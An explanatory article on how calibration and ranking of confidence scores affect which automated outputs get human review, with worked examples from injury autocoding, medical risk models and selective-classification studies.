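# Which kind of calibration matters when a model's confidence decides what people review

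## Confidence scores, oversight decisions and what calibration means

A confidence score is the probability, from 0 to 1, that an automated system assigns to its output being right. Organisations use these scores to divide work between software, which handles the high-scoring cases, and people, who handle the rest. How well this works depends partly on calibration, which is how closely the scores match how often the outputs are right.

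The US Bureau of Labor Statistics runs a system of this kind. Its survey of workplace injuries collects more than 200,000 written descriptions a year (Oh 2024, *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*), and each one needs a set of numerical codes. *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* (Measure) gives the example of a sanitation worker who slipped on a wet floor while mopping a gym and fractured an arm. The codes for that record cover the occupation (janitor), the nature of the injury (fracture), the body part, the event (a fall) and the source (the floor). A program trained on past records proposes each code together with a probability. The bureau uses the program's code if the probability is above a threshold, and a human coder's code otherwise. The first version of the program was a logistic regression. Since 2021 it has been a transformer, the type of neural network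 behind today's language models.

To set the threshold, the bureau had a panel of experts recode 1,000 cases, then tried thresholds from 0 to 100% to find the one at which the mix of machine and human codes best matched the panel's. On those cases, the program alone matched the panel's occupation code 74.3% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the ordinary manual process, which included regional and national reviewers. The bureau still introduced automatic coding gradually. In 2014 the program assigned 26% of occupation codes and none of the other kinds. By 2018 it assigned an estimated 91% of occupation codes and 60% of codes for the source of the injury.

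The bureau's cutoff is a *review threshold*, the confidence below which a case goes to a person. The system handles all other cases alone, and these are the *unreviewed cases*. Their share of all cases is the *coverage*, which was about 91% for occupation codes in 2018.

Systems differ in what happens when confidence falls below the threshold. Under *abstention* the system gives no answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic rule, which Chow published in 1970. Each abstention carries a fixed penalty, and the system answers only when the probability of the most likely answer is at least one minus that penalty. Under *deferral* another decision-maker decides, as with the injury codes, and whether this helps depends on how good that decision-maker is. Under *escalation* the system asks a person to approve or take over before it acts.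 *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studies language models that make a prediction, such as whether a lender will approve a loan application, and then either implement it or hand the case to a human. *LoMASA* (2026), a sales assistant for business quotes, can pass a case from a fast model to a slower one and finally to a human, with thresholds chosen to hit a target error rate.

Authors use these words loosely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, for example, explain escalating as deferring to the human. It therefore helps to check in each system whether the person receives a case to decide or a proposal to approve.

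### The event that the score predicts

A score of 0.9 is meaningful only if we know which event it refers to. For the injury program, the event is "this code matches the one the expert panel assigned". That is narrower than "this code is true", since Oh reports that two experts who code the same narratives agree only about 70% of the time. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments, a prediction counts as correct when it matches a recorded human decision, which in the content-moderation task is the crowd-workers' label of a comment as toxic or not. A score can predict that agreement very well and carry no information about how much harm a wrong decision would do.

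Systems that work in several steps raise a further choice, because a confidence score can be for one step or for the whole task. Accurate scores for the steps are not enough to determine the chance that the task succeeds, as Lin and colleagues show with a coin example. An agent takes two steps, and each succeeds with probability one half, so a score of 0.5 on each step is accurate. Multiplying the scores gives 0.25 for the whole task. But if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the task succeeds half the time, and if one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the task never succeeds.

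Medical models usually predict the risk that a patient is ill, and a reviewer has to convert that risk into a confidence in the model's output. If the estimated risk is *r*, the confidence is *r* when the output is "ill" and 1 − *r* when it is "not ill". DERM, for example, is an AI system that labels skin lesions for Britain's National Health Service. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* says that a dermatologist reviews every lesion DERM labels as pre-cancer or cancer, and that DERM could discharge around 30% of cases from the urgent pathway. These are patients whose lesions are labelled benign, and NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use* allows hospitals to discharge them with or without a professional's check. Where hospitals discharge them without a check, the relevant confidence is one minus the risk of cancer, so a lesion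 with a 2% risk gets a confidence of 0.98. A model that underestimates the risk of illness is therefore overconfident when it labels a patient "not ill".

The probability that a label is right can also differ from the probability that the recommended action is the better choice. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) evaluates ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women who had surgery. Doctors often use a cutoff of 10%, above which they choose the more extensive operation. At that cutoff the model put 316 women in the low-risk group, of whom 296 (94%) had a benign tumour, and 578 in the high-risk group, of whom 414 (72%) had a malignant one. For a woman with an estimated risk of 15%, the label "malignant" has a confidence of only 0.15, but the rule recommends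 the extensive operation because missing a cancer is much worse than operating unnecessarily. A review policy has to specify which of the two probabilities it uses.

### Ranking and calibration are separate properties

*Ranking* is how well the score puts correct outputs above incorrect ones, regardless of its numerical values. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It is 0.5 for a score with no information and 1 for a perfect ranking. *Calibration* concerns the values themselves. In the ordinary sense, a score is calibrated if 80% of the outputs scored 0.8 are correct, 90% of those scored 0.9 are correct, and so on.

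A score can have either property without the other. Suppose the injury program attached 0.743, its overall accuracy, to every occupation code. The score would be perfectly calibrated, because 74.3% of the codes are right. But it would be useless for choosing which codes to review, because any threshold up to 0.743 leaves them all unreviewed and any higher threshold sends them all to a person.

Suppose instead that every right code scored 0.52 and every wrong one 0.51. The ranking would be perfect, and a threshold of 0.52 would separate the right codes from the wrong ones. But the scores would make no sense as probabilities, and a manager who required 90% confidence would get no automation. Van Calster and colleagues give a similar example using ADNEX. Dividing all its risks by 100 leaves the AUROC at 0.91, but with the 10% cutoff, even a woman at extremely high risk would be steered away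 from the extensive operation.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, tested on 2 million patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional cutoff of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

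Some measures, such as the Brier score, reflect both properties at once. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It improves when confidence scores are more accurate and when they better separate easy cases from hard ones. It is useful for comparing two systems on the same data, but a single Brier score is not enough to tell which property is weak.

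### Four levels of calibration

"Calibrated" has several meanings, some stricter than others. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (2016), Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues ranked four of them for clinical risks. Here are the same levels applied to a confidence score.

| Level | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Mean, or calibration-in-the-large | The average confidence equals the overall share of right outputs. |
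| Weak | The calibration intercept is 0 and the calibration slope is 1. |
| Moderate | Among all cases with score *p*, a share *p* is right. |
| Strong | For every combination of input values, the score equals the share of right outputs. |

A model can easily meet mean calibration by accident, because overestimates and underestimates of its accuracy can offset each other. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual test conditions it ranged from 38 points too low, on loan applications, to 27 points too high, on toxic comments.

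Weak calibration adds a check on spread. It rests on a regression of outcomes on scores, both expressed as log-odds (the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*)):

log-odds of being right = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the score

The coefficient *b* is the calibration slope. The calibration intercept is the value of *a* when *b* is fixed at 1, and it measures whether scores are too high or too low overall. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme. For instance, with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5, outputs scored 0.95 are right only 81% of the time, and outputs scored 0.05 are right 19% of the time. The regression goes back to the statistician David Cox's article "Two further applications of a model for binary regression", which Nuffield College's *Publications of Sir David Cox* lists under 1958.

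This level is called weak because two numbers, the intercept and slope, cannot describe every shape of error. In one simulation with 10,000 patients, Van Calster and colleagues made the outcome depend on the logarithm of a biomarker, then fitted a model that used the raw value. The intercept and slope were perfect, but a flexible curve of outcomes against predictions bent away from the diagonal. Leaving out a strong interaction between two predictors had the same effect. Standard fitting methods guarantee a perfect intercept and slope on the data used to build the model, so these numbers are informative only on new data.

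By "calibration", most people mean moderate calibration, which matches the definition that Lin and colleagues give for language-model agents. The constant score of 0.743 meets this definition, although its slope has no unique value because the scores in the regression don't vary. Moderate calibration is also the level at which the 2016 paper proves that using a model does no worse, on average, than treating everyone or no one.

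Strong calibration would make the score right for every kind of case. Van Calster and colleagues think it desirable and place it in "utopia", for four reasons:

- The form of the model would have to be correct, and the true form is unknown or may not exist.
- Estimates from finite data are imperfect, and even unbiased coefficients tend to combine into predictions that are too extreme.
- The model would have to capture all the curved effects and interactions correctly.
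- Measurements contain errors, which may differ between one hospital and the next.

Even verifying this kind of calibration is close to impossible. In the paper's simulation, patients had four predictors with three values each, which makes 81 possible combinations. With 100 patients, many combinations contained a single person, so their observed rate was 0 or 1. With 10,000 patients to build the model and another 10,000 to test it, the observed rates still did not match the predicted ones. They did with 10 million of each. Verification is much harder for a program that reads free text, because each text is its own combination of input values and few texts ever repeat.

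### Subgroups, between moderate and strong

The two top levels differ a lot. Suppose the injury program scores 1,000 occupation codes at 0.9, and 900 of them are right. Half of the 1,000 come from hospitals, where 98% are right, and half from building sites, where 82% are. The score is exactly right for the pool, but too low for the hospital codes and too high for the building-site codes. *Grouping loss* is the loss that remains when a calibrated score gives one value to cases with different true probabilities.

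*Subgroup calibration* means moderate calibration within a group defined by facts known before the decision, such as the type of workplace. When each case belongs to exactly one group, moderate calibration in every group guarantees moderate calibration overall, but the reverse is not true. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues describe subgroup checks as an intermediate step beyond moderate calibration, and they plot ADNEX's calibration separately for premenopausal and postmenopausal patients. NICE had a similar concern about DERM, so patients with black or brown skin get an additional professional review while evidence accumulates, because skin cancer is rarer among them and the system's performance is less certain.

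The amount of data limits how finely cases can be grouped, because very small groups don't give reliable rates. Multicalibration, a more recent idea from computer science, requires approximate calibration in every group of a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap.

Subgroup calibration falls exactly between moderate and strong calibration only when the model's own inputs define the subgroups, because strong calibration is defined relative to those inputs. If smoking status is not an input, a model can be strongly calibrated and still be miscalibrated for smokers and non-smokers separately. Checking subgroups defined by a variable outside the model can therefore catch errors that even strong calibration permits.

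These labels are not standard. Ebrahim (2026), a master's thesis on logistic regression titled *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms*, defines "strong calibration" with the formula for what the 2016 hierarchy calls moderate calibration. It then assesses strong calibration with the calibration slope, which belongs to the weak level, though it notes a few paragraphs later that a miscalibrated model can have an ideal intercept and slope. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju call a score "perfectly calibrated" when it equals the true probability, which is closer to strong calibration if read case by case. When a document describes a score as strongly or perfectly calibrated, the formula or statistic it uses is a better guide to the meaning than the adjective.

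### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning papers often condense moderate calibration into one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts *n* cases into bins by score. For each bin *m*, which holds *nₘ* cases, one takes the average confidence confₘ and the share of right outputs accₘ. The ECE is the average gap between them, weighted by the size of the bin:

ECE = Σₘ (*nₘ* / *n*) × |accₘ − confₘ|

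Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases and three bins.

| Scores | Cases | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The ECE is 0.04. A constant score of 0.743 would have an ECE of 0, so a low ECE is not evidence that a score can pick out the cases that need review.

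Averaging hides errors inside a bin. Suppose the top bin held 250 outputs scored 0.91, of which 99% were right, and 250 scored 0.99, of which 91% were right. The average confidence and the share right would both be 0.95, so the bin would contribute nothing to the ECE, even though the outputs with the higher score were right less often. Changing the number of bins, or choosing between bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of cases, can also change which of two methods scores better, as Lin and colleagues point out.

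Pooling different kinds of cases in one bin can also hide miscalibration. When Lin and colleagues ran four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, an ECE computed over all steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs. For reasons like these, Van Calster and colleagues treat the calibration plot with confidence intervals as the main tool and summary numbers as secondary. A plot also shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, which ECE does not because its formula uses absolute values.

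For a review policy, the location of the calibration error matters most. With a review threshold of 0.9, the 500 cases in the top bin of the table's example go unreviewed. Their average confidence is 0.95, so they should contain about 25 errors, but they contain 55. Suppose a second score is perfectly calibrated in the upper two bins, but its lowest bin has an average confidence of 0.60 when 80% of the outputs are right. Its ECE is also 0.04, but its unreviewed cases contain the expected 25 errors, because all of the miscalibration is in cases that people would review anyway.

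## Working out what a review policy needs from the score

An organisation can choose which cases to leave unreviewed by weighing the cost of errors, by filling its reviewers' available hours, or by promising a maximum error rate. It may also use the score to predict errors and workload, or share it with teams whose costs differ. A score good enough for one of these uses can be inadequate for another. For simplicity, the derivations assume that a review always produces the right answer, although real reviewers make mistakes.

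### Weighing an error against a review

Let *c*ᵣ be the cost of one review, *c*ₑ the cost of an error that nobody catches, and *p* the probability that the output is right. If the system acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c*ₑ. If a person reviews the case, the cost is *c*ᵣ. Acting alone is at least as cheap when

(1 − *p*) × *c*ₑ ≤ *c*ᵣ, which is the same as *p* ≥ 1 − *c*ᵣ/*c*ₑ.

The right-hand side is the review threshold. If an error costs as much as 10 reviews, the threshold is 1 − 1/10 = 0.90. An output with a 95% chance of being right has an expected error cost of half a review, so the system should act without review. At 80%, the expected error cost is two reviews, so a person should review the output. The threshold is 0.75 if an error costs as much as 4 reviews, and 0.98 if it costs as much as 50.

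Chow's rule of 1970 is the same formula with the cost of an error set to 1. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove a version for systems that escalate, in which this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost if the score equals the true probability in every case.

Moderate calibration is enough for a slightly weaker result. Among cases with score *s*, a share *s* is right, so letting the model act alone on them leads to an average loss of (1 − *s*) × *c*ₑ per case, and the comparison with *c*ᵣ is the same as before. No other rule that uses only the score does better, though a rule with more information about each case might.

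Most errors in the score do no harm. With a threshold of 0.90, an output scored 0.99 whose true probability is 0.93 goes unreviewed, as it should. An error does harm only when the score and the true probability are on opposite sides of the threshold. An output scored 0.95 with a true probability of 0.85 goes unreviewed at an expected cost of 1.5 reviews, although reviewing it would have cost 1. An output scored 0.85 with a true probability of 0.95 gets a review, although leaving it unreviewed would have had an expected cost of only 0.5. In general, the avoidable cost is *c*ₑ times the distance between the true probability and the threshold. So outputs scored above 0.90 must be at least 90% likely to be right, and outputs scored below it must be less likely than that.

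DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also work out what a constant bias does. Suppose every score is too high by an amount *μ*. The system escalates when *p* + *μ* is below the threshold *t*, which means when *p* is below *t* − *μ*. The effective threshold has therefore moved from *t* to *t* − *μ*. To see what that costs, they write the expected cost as a function of the threshold and differentiate it. The derivative at a threshold *τ* is

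*f*(*τ*) × [*c*ᵣ − (1 − *τ*) × *c*ₑ],

where *f*(*τ*) is the density of cases with true probability *τ*. The bracket is negative below the optimal threshold and positive above it, so cost rises as the threshold moves away in either direction.

A small bias in the scores causes a modest loss, but the loss grows quickly as the bias increases. Take a review threshold of 0.90, which treats one error as equivalent to ten reviews. If scores are 0.05 too high, cases with true probabilities between 0.85 and 0.90 should be reviewed but aren't. Suppose there are 1,000 such cases, spread evenly over that range. On average 12.5% of them are wrong, so the errors are equivalent to 1,250 reviews, while reviewing the cases would take 1,000. The avoidable loss is 250 reviews. If the bias is 0.10 and cases are equally dense down to 0.80, there are 2,000 such cases and the avoidable loss is 1,000 reviews, four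 times as large for twice the bias.

### Filling a fixed number of review hours

Suppose that reviewers have time to check only 200 of every 1,000 outputs, however serious an error would be. To leave the fewest errors in the other 800, they should check the 200 outputs that are least likely to be right. If the scores rank the outputs well, these are the 200 with the lowest scores.

Only which outputs fall below the cut matters, not the numerical values of their scores. Halving or squaring every score would send the same 200 outputs to review, and so would reordering the lowest 200 among themselves or the top 800 among themselves. AUROC also depends on the order within each group, so it can improve without changing which outputs get reviewed.

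Cases often arrive one at a time, so the team needs a cutoff in advance. It can use the score below which 20% of past cases fell. This requires no labelled cases, but the share of new cases below the cutoff will not be exactly 20%. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) put the typical deviation on the order of √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*) for a target coverage *c* and *m* past cases. With 80% coverage and 1,000 past cases, that is about 1.3 percentage points, or 13 more or fewer reviews than planned per 1,000 outputs.

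Calibration becomes relevant again if some errors cost more than others. Reviewers' time is then best used on the cases with the highest expected loss, which is (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error in that case, where *p* is the probability that the output is correct. An output with a probability of 0.98 and an error cost of 100 has an expected loss of 2. One with a probability of 0.90 and an error cost of 10 has an expected loss of 1, so the first should be reviewed before it, despite its higher probability. But if the model scored these outputs 0.995 and 0.94, the calculated losses would be 0.5 and 0.6, and the second would be reviewed first even though the scores are in the right order.

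If a score ranks outputs badly, reviewing more of them can lower accuracy among those left unreviewed. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that raising the threshold never lowers this accuracy exactly when, for any two scores *a* < *b*, outputs scored between *a* and *b* are right no more often than outputs scored *b* or higher. A badly calibrated score can meet this condition because it depends only on how the score orders the outputs.

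Doku shows a failure on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, using a model trained on earlier ratings and tested on later ones. The confidence score was based on how many past ratings the user and the film had. Removing the least confident 10% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 stars, but removing 25% raised it to 1.035, which is worse than removing none. Doku attributes this to a drift in tastes, which a count of old ratings gives no information about. When the score came from the disagreement among five models trained with different random seeds, removing 25% reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

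### Promising an error rate

A contract may instead require at least 90% of unreviewed outputs to be right. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) expresses this as an optimisation problem, which is to maximise coverage subject to a minimum accuracy on the cases the system handles alone. It also proves a standard guarantee that if the score is moderately calibrated and the system acts alone only at scores of *t* or higher, its accuracy on those cases is at least *t*.

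The proof takes three lines. Write *S* for the score.

1. Accuracy among cases with *S* ≥ *t* is the average, over those cases, of the probability of being right given *S*.
2. By moderate calibration, the probability of being right given *S* is *S*, so this accuracy equals the average score of those cases.
3. Every one of those scores is at least *t*, so their average is at least *t*.

The promise can hold under a weaker condition than the proof assumes. It is enough for the average confidence among unreviewed cases to equal the share of those cases that are right, because errors in individual scores can cancel out. Underconfidence wastes reviews but doesn't break the promise. Overconfidence breaks it only if it exceeds the margin between the average score and the threshold. In the earlier example of expected calibration error, the 500 outputs scored 0.9 or higher had an average confidence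 of 0.95 and were right 89% of the time. The margin was 5 points and the overconfidence was 6, so a promise of 90% accuracy would fail by one point.

The margin can be wide for a good score. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a decision model, a neural network that picks one of several offered answers and gives each a probability without writing out any reasoning. The 27-billion-parameter version, GLiDE V1.2, had an expected calibration error of 2.0% on a sample from the Hugging Face Decision Index, a public benchmark. The table gives its coverage, accuracy and number of unreviewed errors at different thresholds.

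| Review threshold | Coverage | Accuracy of unreviewed answers | Unreviewed errors per 1,000 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 81.5% | 185 |
| 0.5 | 90.8% | 86.2% | 125 |
| 0.6 | 82.9% | 89.5% | 87 |
| 0.7 | 76.1% | 92.0% | 61 |
| 0.8 | 67.9% | 95.0% | 34 |
| 0.9 | 56.0% | 97.4% | 15 |

Someone who has promised 95% accuracy can set the threshold at 0.8 and leave 68% of the answers unreviewed. If they set it at 0.95 to match the promised accuracy, they would leave fewer than 56% unreviewed.

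A promise and a cost threshold can treat the same answers differently. These figures imply that the answers scored between 0.8 and 0.9, about 12% of the total, were right about 84% of the time. The 95% promise applies to the average of all answers above the line, so these can go unreviewed because the better answers pull that average up. A cost threshold depends on the answers close to the line. If an error is as bad as 10 reviews, leaving one of these answers unchecked is as bad, on average, as about 1.6 reviews, so a person should review it.

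A review policy can deliver the accuracy it promises on unreviewed cases and still be useless if almost no case clears the threshold. Joren and colleagues trained models to diagnose melanoma from photographs by first detecting named features, such as irregular blood vessels, and then using those to predict the diagnosis. No case reached a confidence of 0.90 when the second step ignored the uncertainty in the first, but 14% did when it took that uncertainty into account. The policy therefore needs a score that is calibrated among the unreviewed cases, so that the promised accuracy holds, and that ranks cases well enough for many of them to skip review at that accuracy.

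### Forecasting errors and workload

A manager may want to know how many errors to expect next month. If the system acts alone on *n* cases with scores *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the expected number of errors is the sum of (1 − *pᵢ*), or *n* × (1 − the average score). Calibration-in-the-large is therefore enough, provided it holds on those *n* cases.

In the benchmark sample, GLiDE V1.2 had an average confidence of 82.6% and an accuracy of 81.5%. For 10,000 such answers, its scores would predict 1,740 errors, but the true number would be about 1,850. Allahyar and colleagues report that another model, Jev 1.14, had an average confidence 7.3 points above its accuracy, so a forecast from its scores for 10,000 answers would be about 730 errors too low.

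A forecast of errors among the unreviewed cases requires average confidence to match accuracy in those cases, and a match across all cases doesn't guarantee that. Suppose 500 of 1,000 outputs score above the threshold and skip review. If confidence is 6 points too high in that half and 6 points too low in the other, the overall average is exactly right, but the unreviewed half contains 30 more errors than forecast.

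Even when a score is perfectly calibrated, the number of errors varies by chance. With 500 unreviewed cases in a month and an average confidence of 0.95, the expected number of errors is 25, with a standard deviation of about 5 if errors are independent. A month with 30 errors is unremarkable, but 55 would be hard to explain by chance.

The number of escalations is easier to predict because it is the number of scores below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, GLiDE V1.2 would send 321 of every 1,000 answers in the sample to people, and we can count them without knowing which answers are right. A badly calibrated score therefore gives as good a staffing forecast as a well-calibrated one, as long as future scores have the same distribution as past ones.

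### Serving users with different costs

Sometimes several users rely on the same score. Suppose one department considers an error as bad as 2 reviews, another as bad as 10 and a third as bad as 50. Their thresholds are 0.50, 0.90 and 0.98, and the score has to be right both above and below each one. If the developer doesn't know how users weigh errors against reviews, or if those weightings may change, any value could become a threshold.

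To be safe for every user, a score therefore needs moderate calibration over its whole range. Suppose that outputs scored 0.85 are right 95% of the time. A user with a threshold of 0.90 reviews them unnecessarily. Users with thresholds of 0.80 or 0.97 lose nothing, because both 0.85 and 0.95 fall on the same side of their thresholds. In general, whenever the share of correct outputs differs from the score, a user whose threshold lies between the two makes the wrong choice on those outputs. Conversely, the argument for a single cost threshold shows that a moderately calibrated score gives each user the best rule that uses the score alone.

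### What recalibration does to the choice of cases

Recalibration, the usual remedy for miscalibration, replaces a score with a corrected one fitted on labelled cases. Rabanser and Papernot studied which policies it can help by comparing real systems with a perfect selector.

Let *a* be the accuracy over all cases. A perfect selector would leave wrong outputs unreviewed only after it had run out of correct ones. Its accuracy at coverage *c* would be 1 if *c* ≤ *a*, and *a*/*c* if *c* > *a*. The *selective-classification gap* is this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy. For GLiDE V1.2, where *a* is 0.815, this formula gives a gap of 2.6 points at 56% coverage. At 83% coverage, the ideal accuracy is 98.3% and the actual accuracy is 89.5%, a gap of 8.8 points.

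Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five sources:

- **Noise.** Some outcomes are unpredictable from the inputs, even for the best possible model.
- **A limited model.** A weak model gives wrong answers where a better one would be right.
- **Ranking error.** The score selects the wrong cases. This is the accuracy on the best possible selection of the same size, minus the accuracy on the actual selection.
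- **Sampling error.** A finite test set gives an imprecise estimate of the gap.
- **Practical slack.** Training is imperfect, and the cases in use may differ from those in training.

The earlier example of 1,000 injury codes, all scored 0.9, shows how noise and ranking error combine. At 50% coverage, a perfect selector would reach 100% accuracy, choosing the hospital codes would reach 98%, and choosing at random among the equal scores would reach 90%. Of the 10-point gap between perfect and random selection, 2 points can't be recovered by any score based only on the type of workplace, and the other 8 are ranking error.

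The paper's theorem, as printed, is not always true. It states that, sampling error aside, the gap is at most the sum of the terms for noise, a limited model and ranking. But if the right answer is "yes" for a random 20% of cases and a classifier always answers "yes", then at 10% coverage the perfect selector reaches 100% accuracy and the classifier 20%, a gap of 80 points. The noise term is 20 points, and the paper's formulas give zero for the other two. The terms are useful for finding causes of the gap, but their sum is not a reliable upper limit on its size.

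The result about recalibration doesn't depend on that theorem. If the corrected score always rises when the original score rises, the top 80% of cases are the same before and after the correction. At 80% coverage, the same cases therefore go unreviewed, so their accuracy and the gap don't change. Correcting the calibration intercept and slope keeps the cases in the same order whenever the slope is positive.

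Some common recalibration methods merge scores, which can make the selection worse. Histogram binning gives every case in a bin the same corrected score. If 500 cases end up with a score of 0.89 and reviewers have time for 100 of them, the choice among the 500 is arbitrary. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, also produces ties. Rabanser and Papernot recommend against binning for this purpose, but breaking ties by the original score avoids the problem.

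A neural network computes a number, called a logit, for each possible answer and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant *T* before the conversion, and a *T* above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. This preserves the order of cases when there are two possible answers but can change it when there are three or more, as in this example from the paper.

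| Logits for the three answers | Confidence at *T* = 1 | Confidence at *T* = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The first case starts with the higher confidence and ends with the lower one. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are very rare because two cases have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. That argument is weak, since any pair whose confidences cross between a temperature of 1 and the fitted temperature stays swapped. Their measurements are better evidence that swaps are very rare.

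They trained three image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and tried four ways to get a score. The plain score is the highest probability the network assigns to any category. Self-adaptive training adjusts uncertain labels during training. An ensemble averages five separately trained networks. The results below are from Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025). Each cell shows the gap averaged over all coverage levels, then the expected calibration error.

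| Score | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

On the small network, temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error but did not change the gap. The ensemble had more than twice the calibration error of the temperature-scaled score, but a clearly smaller gap. A team with fixed review hours should prefer the ensemble. A team with a numerical threshold could also use the ensemble and then recalibrate it.

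Other experiments in the paper varied the remaining sources of the gap. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the average gap was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 language model and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter version. The smaller model's gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Temperature scaling again reduced the calibration error without shrinking the gap. Most of the paper's experiments used images, and the language-model tests covered only multiple-choice questions, scored by the probability of the first answer token.

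Improving the order requires changing the model or its inputs. To test whether there is room for improvement, Rabanser and Papernot suggest training a second network on the model's internal features and checking whether it predicts the model's mistakes better than the confidence score does. On CIFAR-100, the second network did better than the plain and temperature-scaled scores, but hardly better than the ensemble's.

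Doku gives an example from online advertising, where the score should separate sessions that lead to a purchase from those that don't. With hand-set weights, 9.3% of low-confidence sessions led to a purchase, compared with 6.9% of medium-confidence sessions. A logistic regression on the same inputs put the tiers in the right order, with purchase rates of 4.8%, 7.6% and 14.5% from lowest to highest confidence. An increasing transformation of the original score could not have corrected the order.

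### Why a numerical threshold still depends on calibration

Calibration is irrelevant to choosing what people review when review capacity is fixed and all errors are equally serious. It can matter when a policy compares the score with a number.

For the earlier overconfident score with *a* = 0 and a slope of 0.5, the true log-odds are half the score's log-odds, so the true odds are the square root of the score's odds. A score of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1, so the true odds are 3 to 1 and the output is right 75% of the time. If an error is as bad as 10 reviews and the system acts alone from 0.90 upwards, it will act on outputs scored 0.90 with an expected loss of 2.5 reviews each. The policy therefore leaves far too much unreviewed, even if the ranking is excellent.

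One fix is to recalibrate the score and keep the threshold at 0.90. The other is to keep the score and raise the threshold to 0.988, where the score's odds of 81 to 1 correspond to true odds of 9 to 1. Both send the same cases to review, because recalibrating doesn't change the order of the cases. Both also require labelled cases to measure how often the model is right at a given score.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics tuned its threshold by trying every value against its expert panel. Joren and colleagues likewise suggest tuning the threshold on labelled data if a model is not calibrated. A tuned threshold makes calibration unnecessary only for the purpose it was tuned for. If an error used to be as bad as 10 reviews and is now as bad as 20, someone with a calibrated score can move the threshold to 0.95 straight away, while someone with an uncalibrated score has to search again.

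The table lists what each policy requires when reviewers are always right and all errors cost the same.

| Policy | How it uses the score | What has to be right | What can be wrong without harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost threshold | The system acts alone at 1 − (review cost / error cost) or above | The side of the threshold on which the true share right falls, for each score | Values that stay on the correct side |
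| Fixed review capacity | The lowest-scored cases go to people | Ranking across the cut | All numerical values |
| Promised accuracy among unreviewed cases | The system acts alone at or above the promised accuracy | Average confidence among unreviewed cases; ranking determines coverage | Errors that cancel above the threshold, and underconfidence |
| Forecast of errors | Add up 1 − *p* over the cases of interest | Calibration-in-the-large on those cases | Individual scores, if the average is right |
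| Forecast of escalations | Count the scores below the threshold | A stable distribution of scores | Calibration and ranking |
| Several users, or unknown costs | Each user sets a threshold | Moderate calibration over the whole range | Differences between cases with the same score, though a finer score would cut costs |

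## Checking the average level and the spread

The easiest way to check the values of a confidence score is to estimate the calibration intercept, which measures error in the average level, and the calibration slope, which measures error in the spread. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues describe these as the "height" and "width" of the predictions. Estimating them takes fewer labelled cases than drawing a full calibration curve. Errors in level also have different causes and fixes from errors in spread.

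### Fitting the recalibration model

Both numbers come from the earlier regression of outcomes on scores, called the logistic recalibration model:

log-odds of being right = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the score

For a score of 0.90, the calculation has four steps.

1. Convert the score to odds: 0.90/0.10 = 9.
2. Take the natural logarithm, which is 2.20.
3. Multiply by *b* and add *a*.
4. Convert the result back to a probability, by raising *e* to that power to get the odds and dividing the odds by one plus the odds.

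The true odds are the score's odds raised to the power *b*, then multiplied by *e*ᵃ. So *a* multiplies the odds of every case by the same factor, while *b* changes the odds by a factor that depends on the score.

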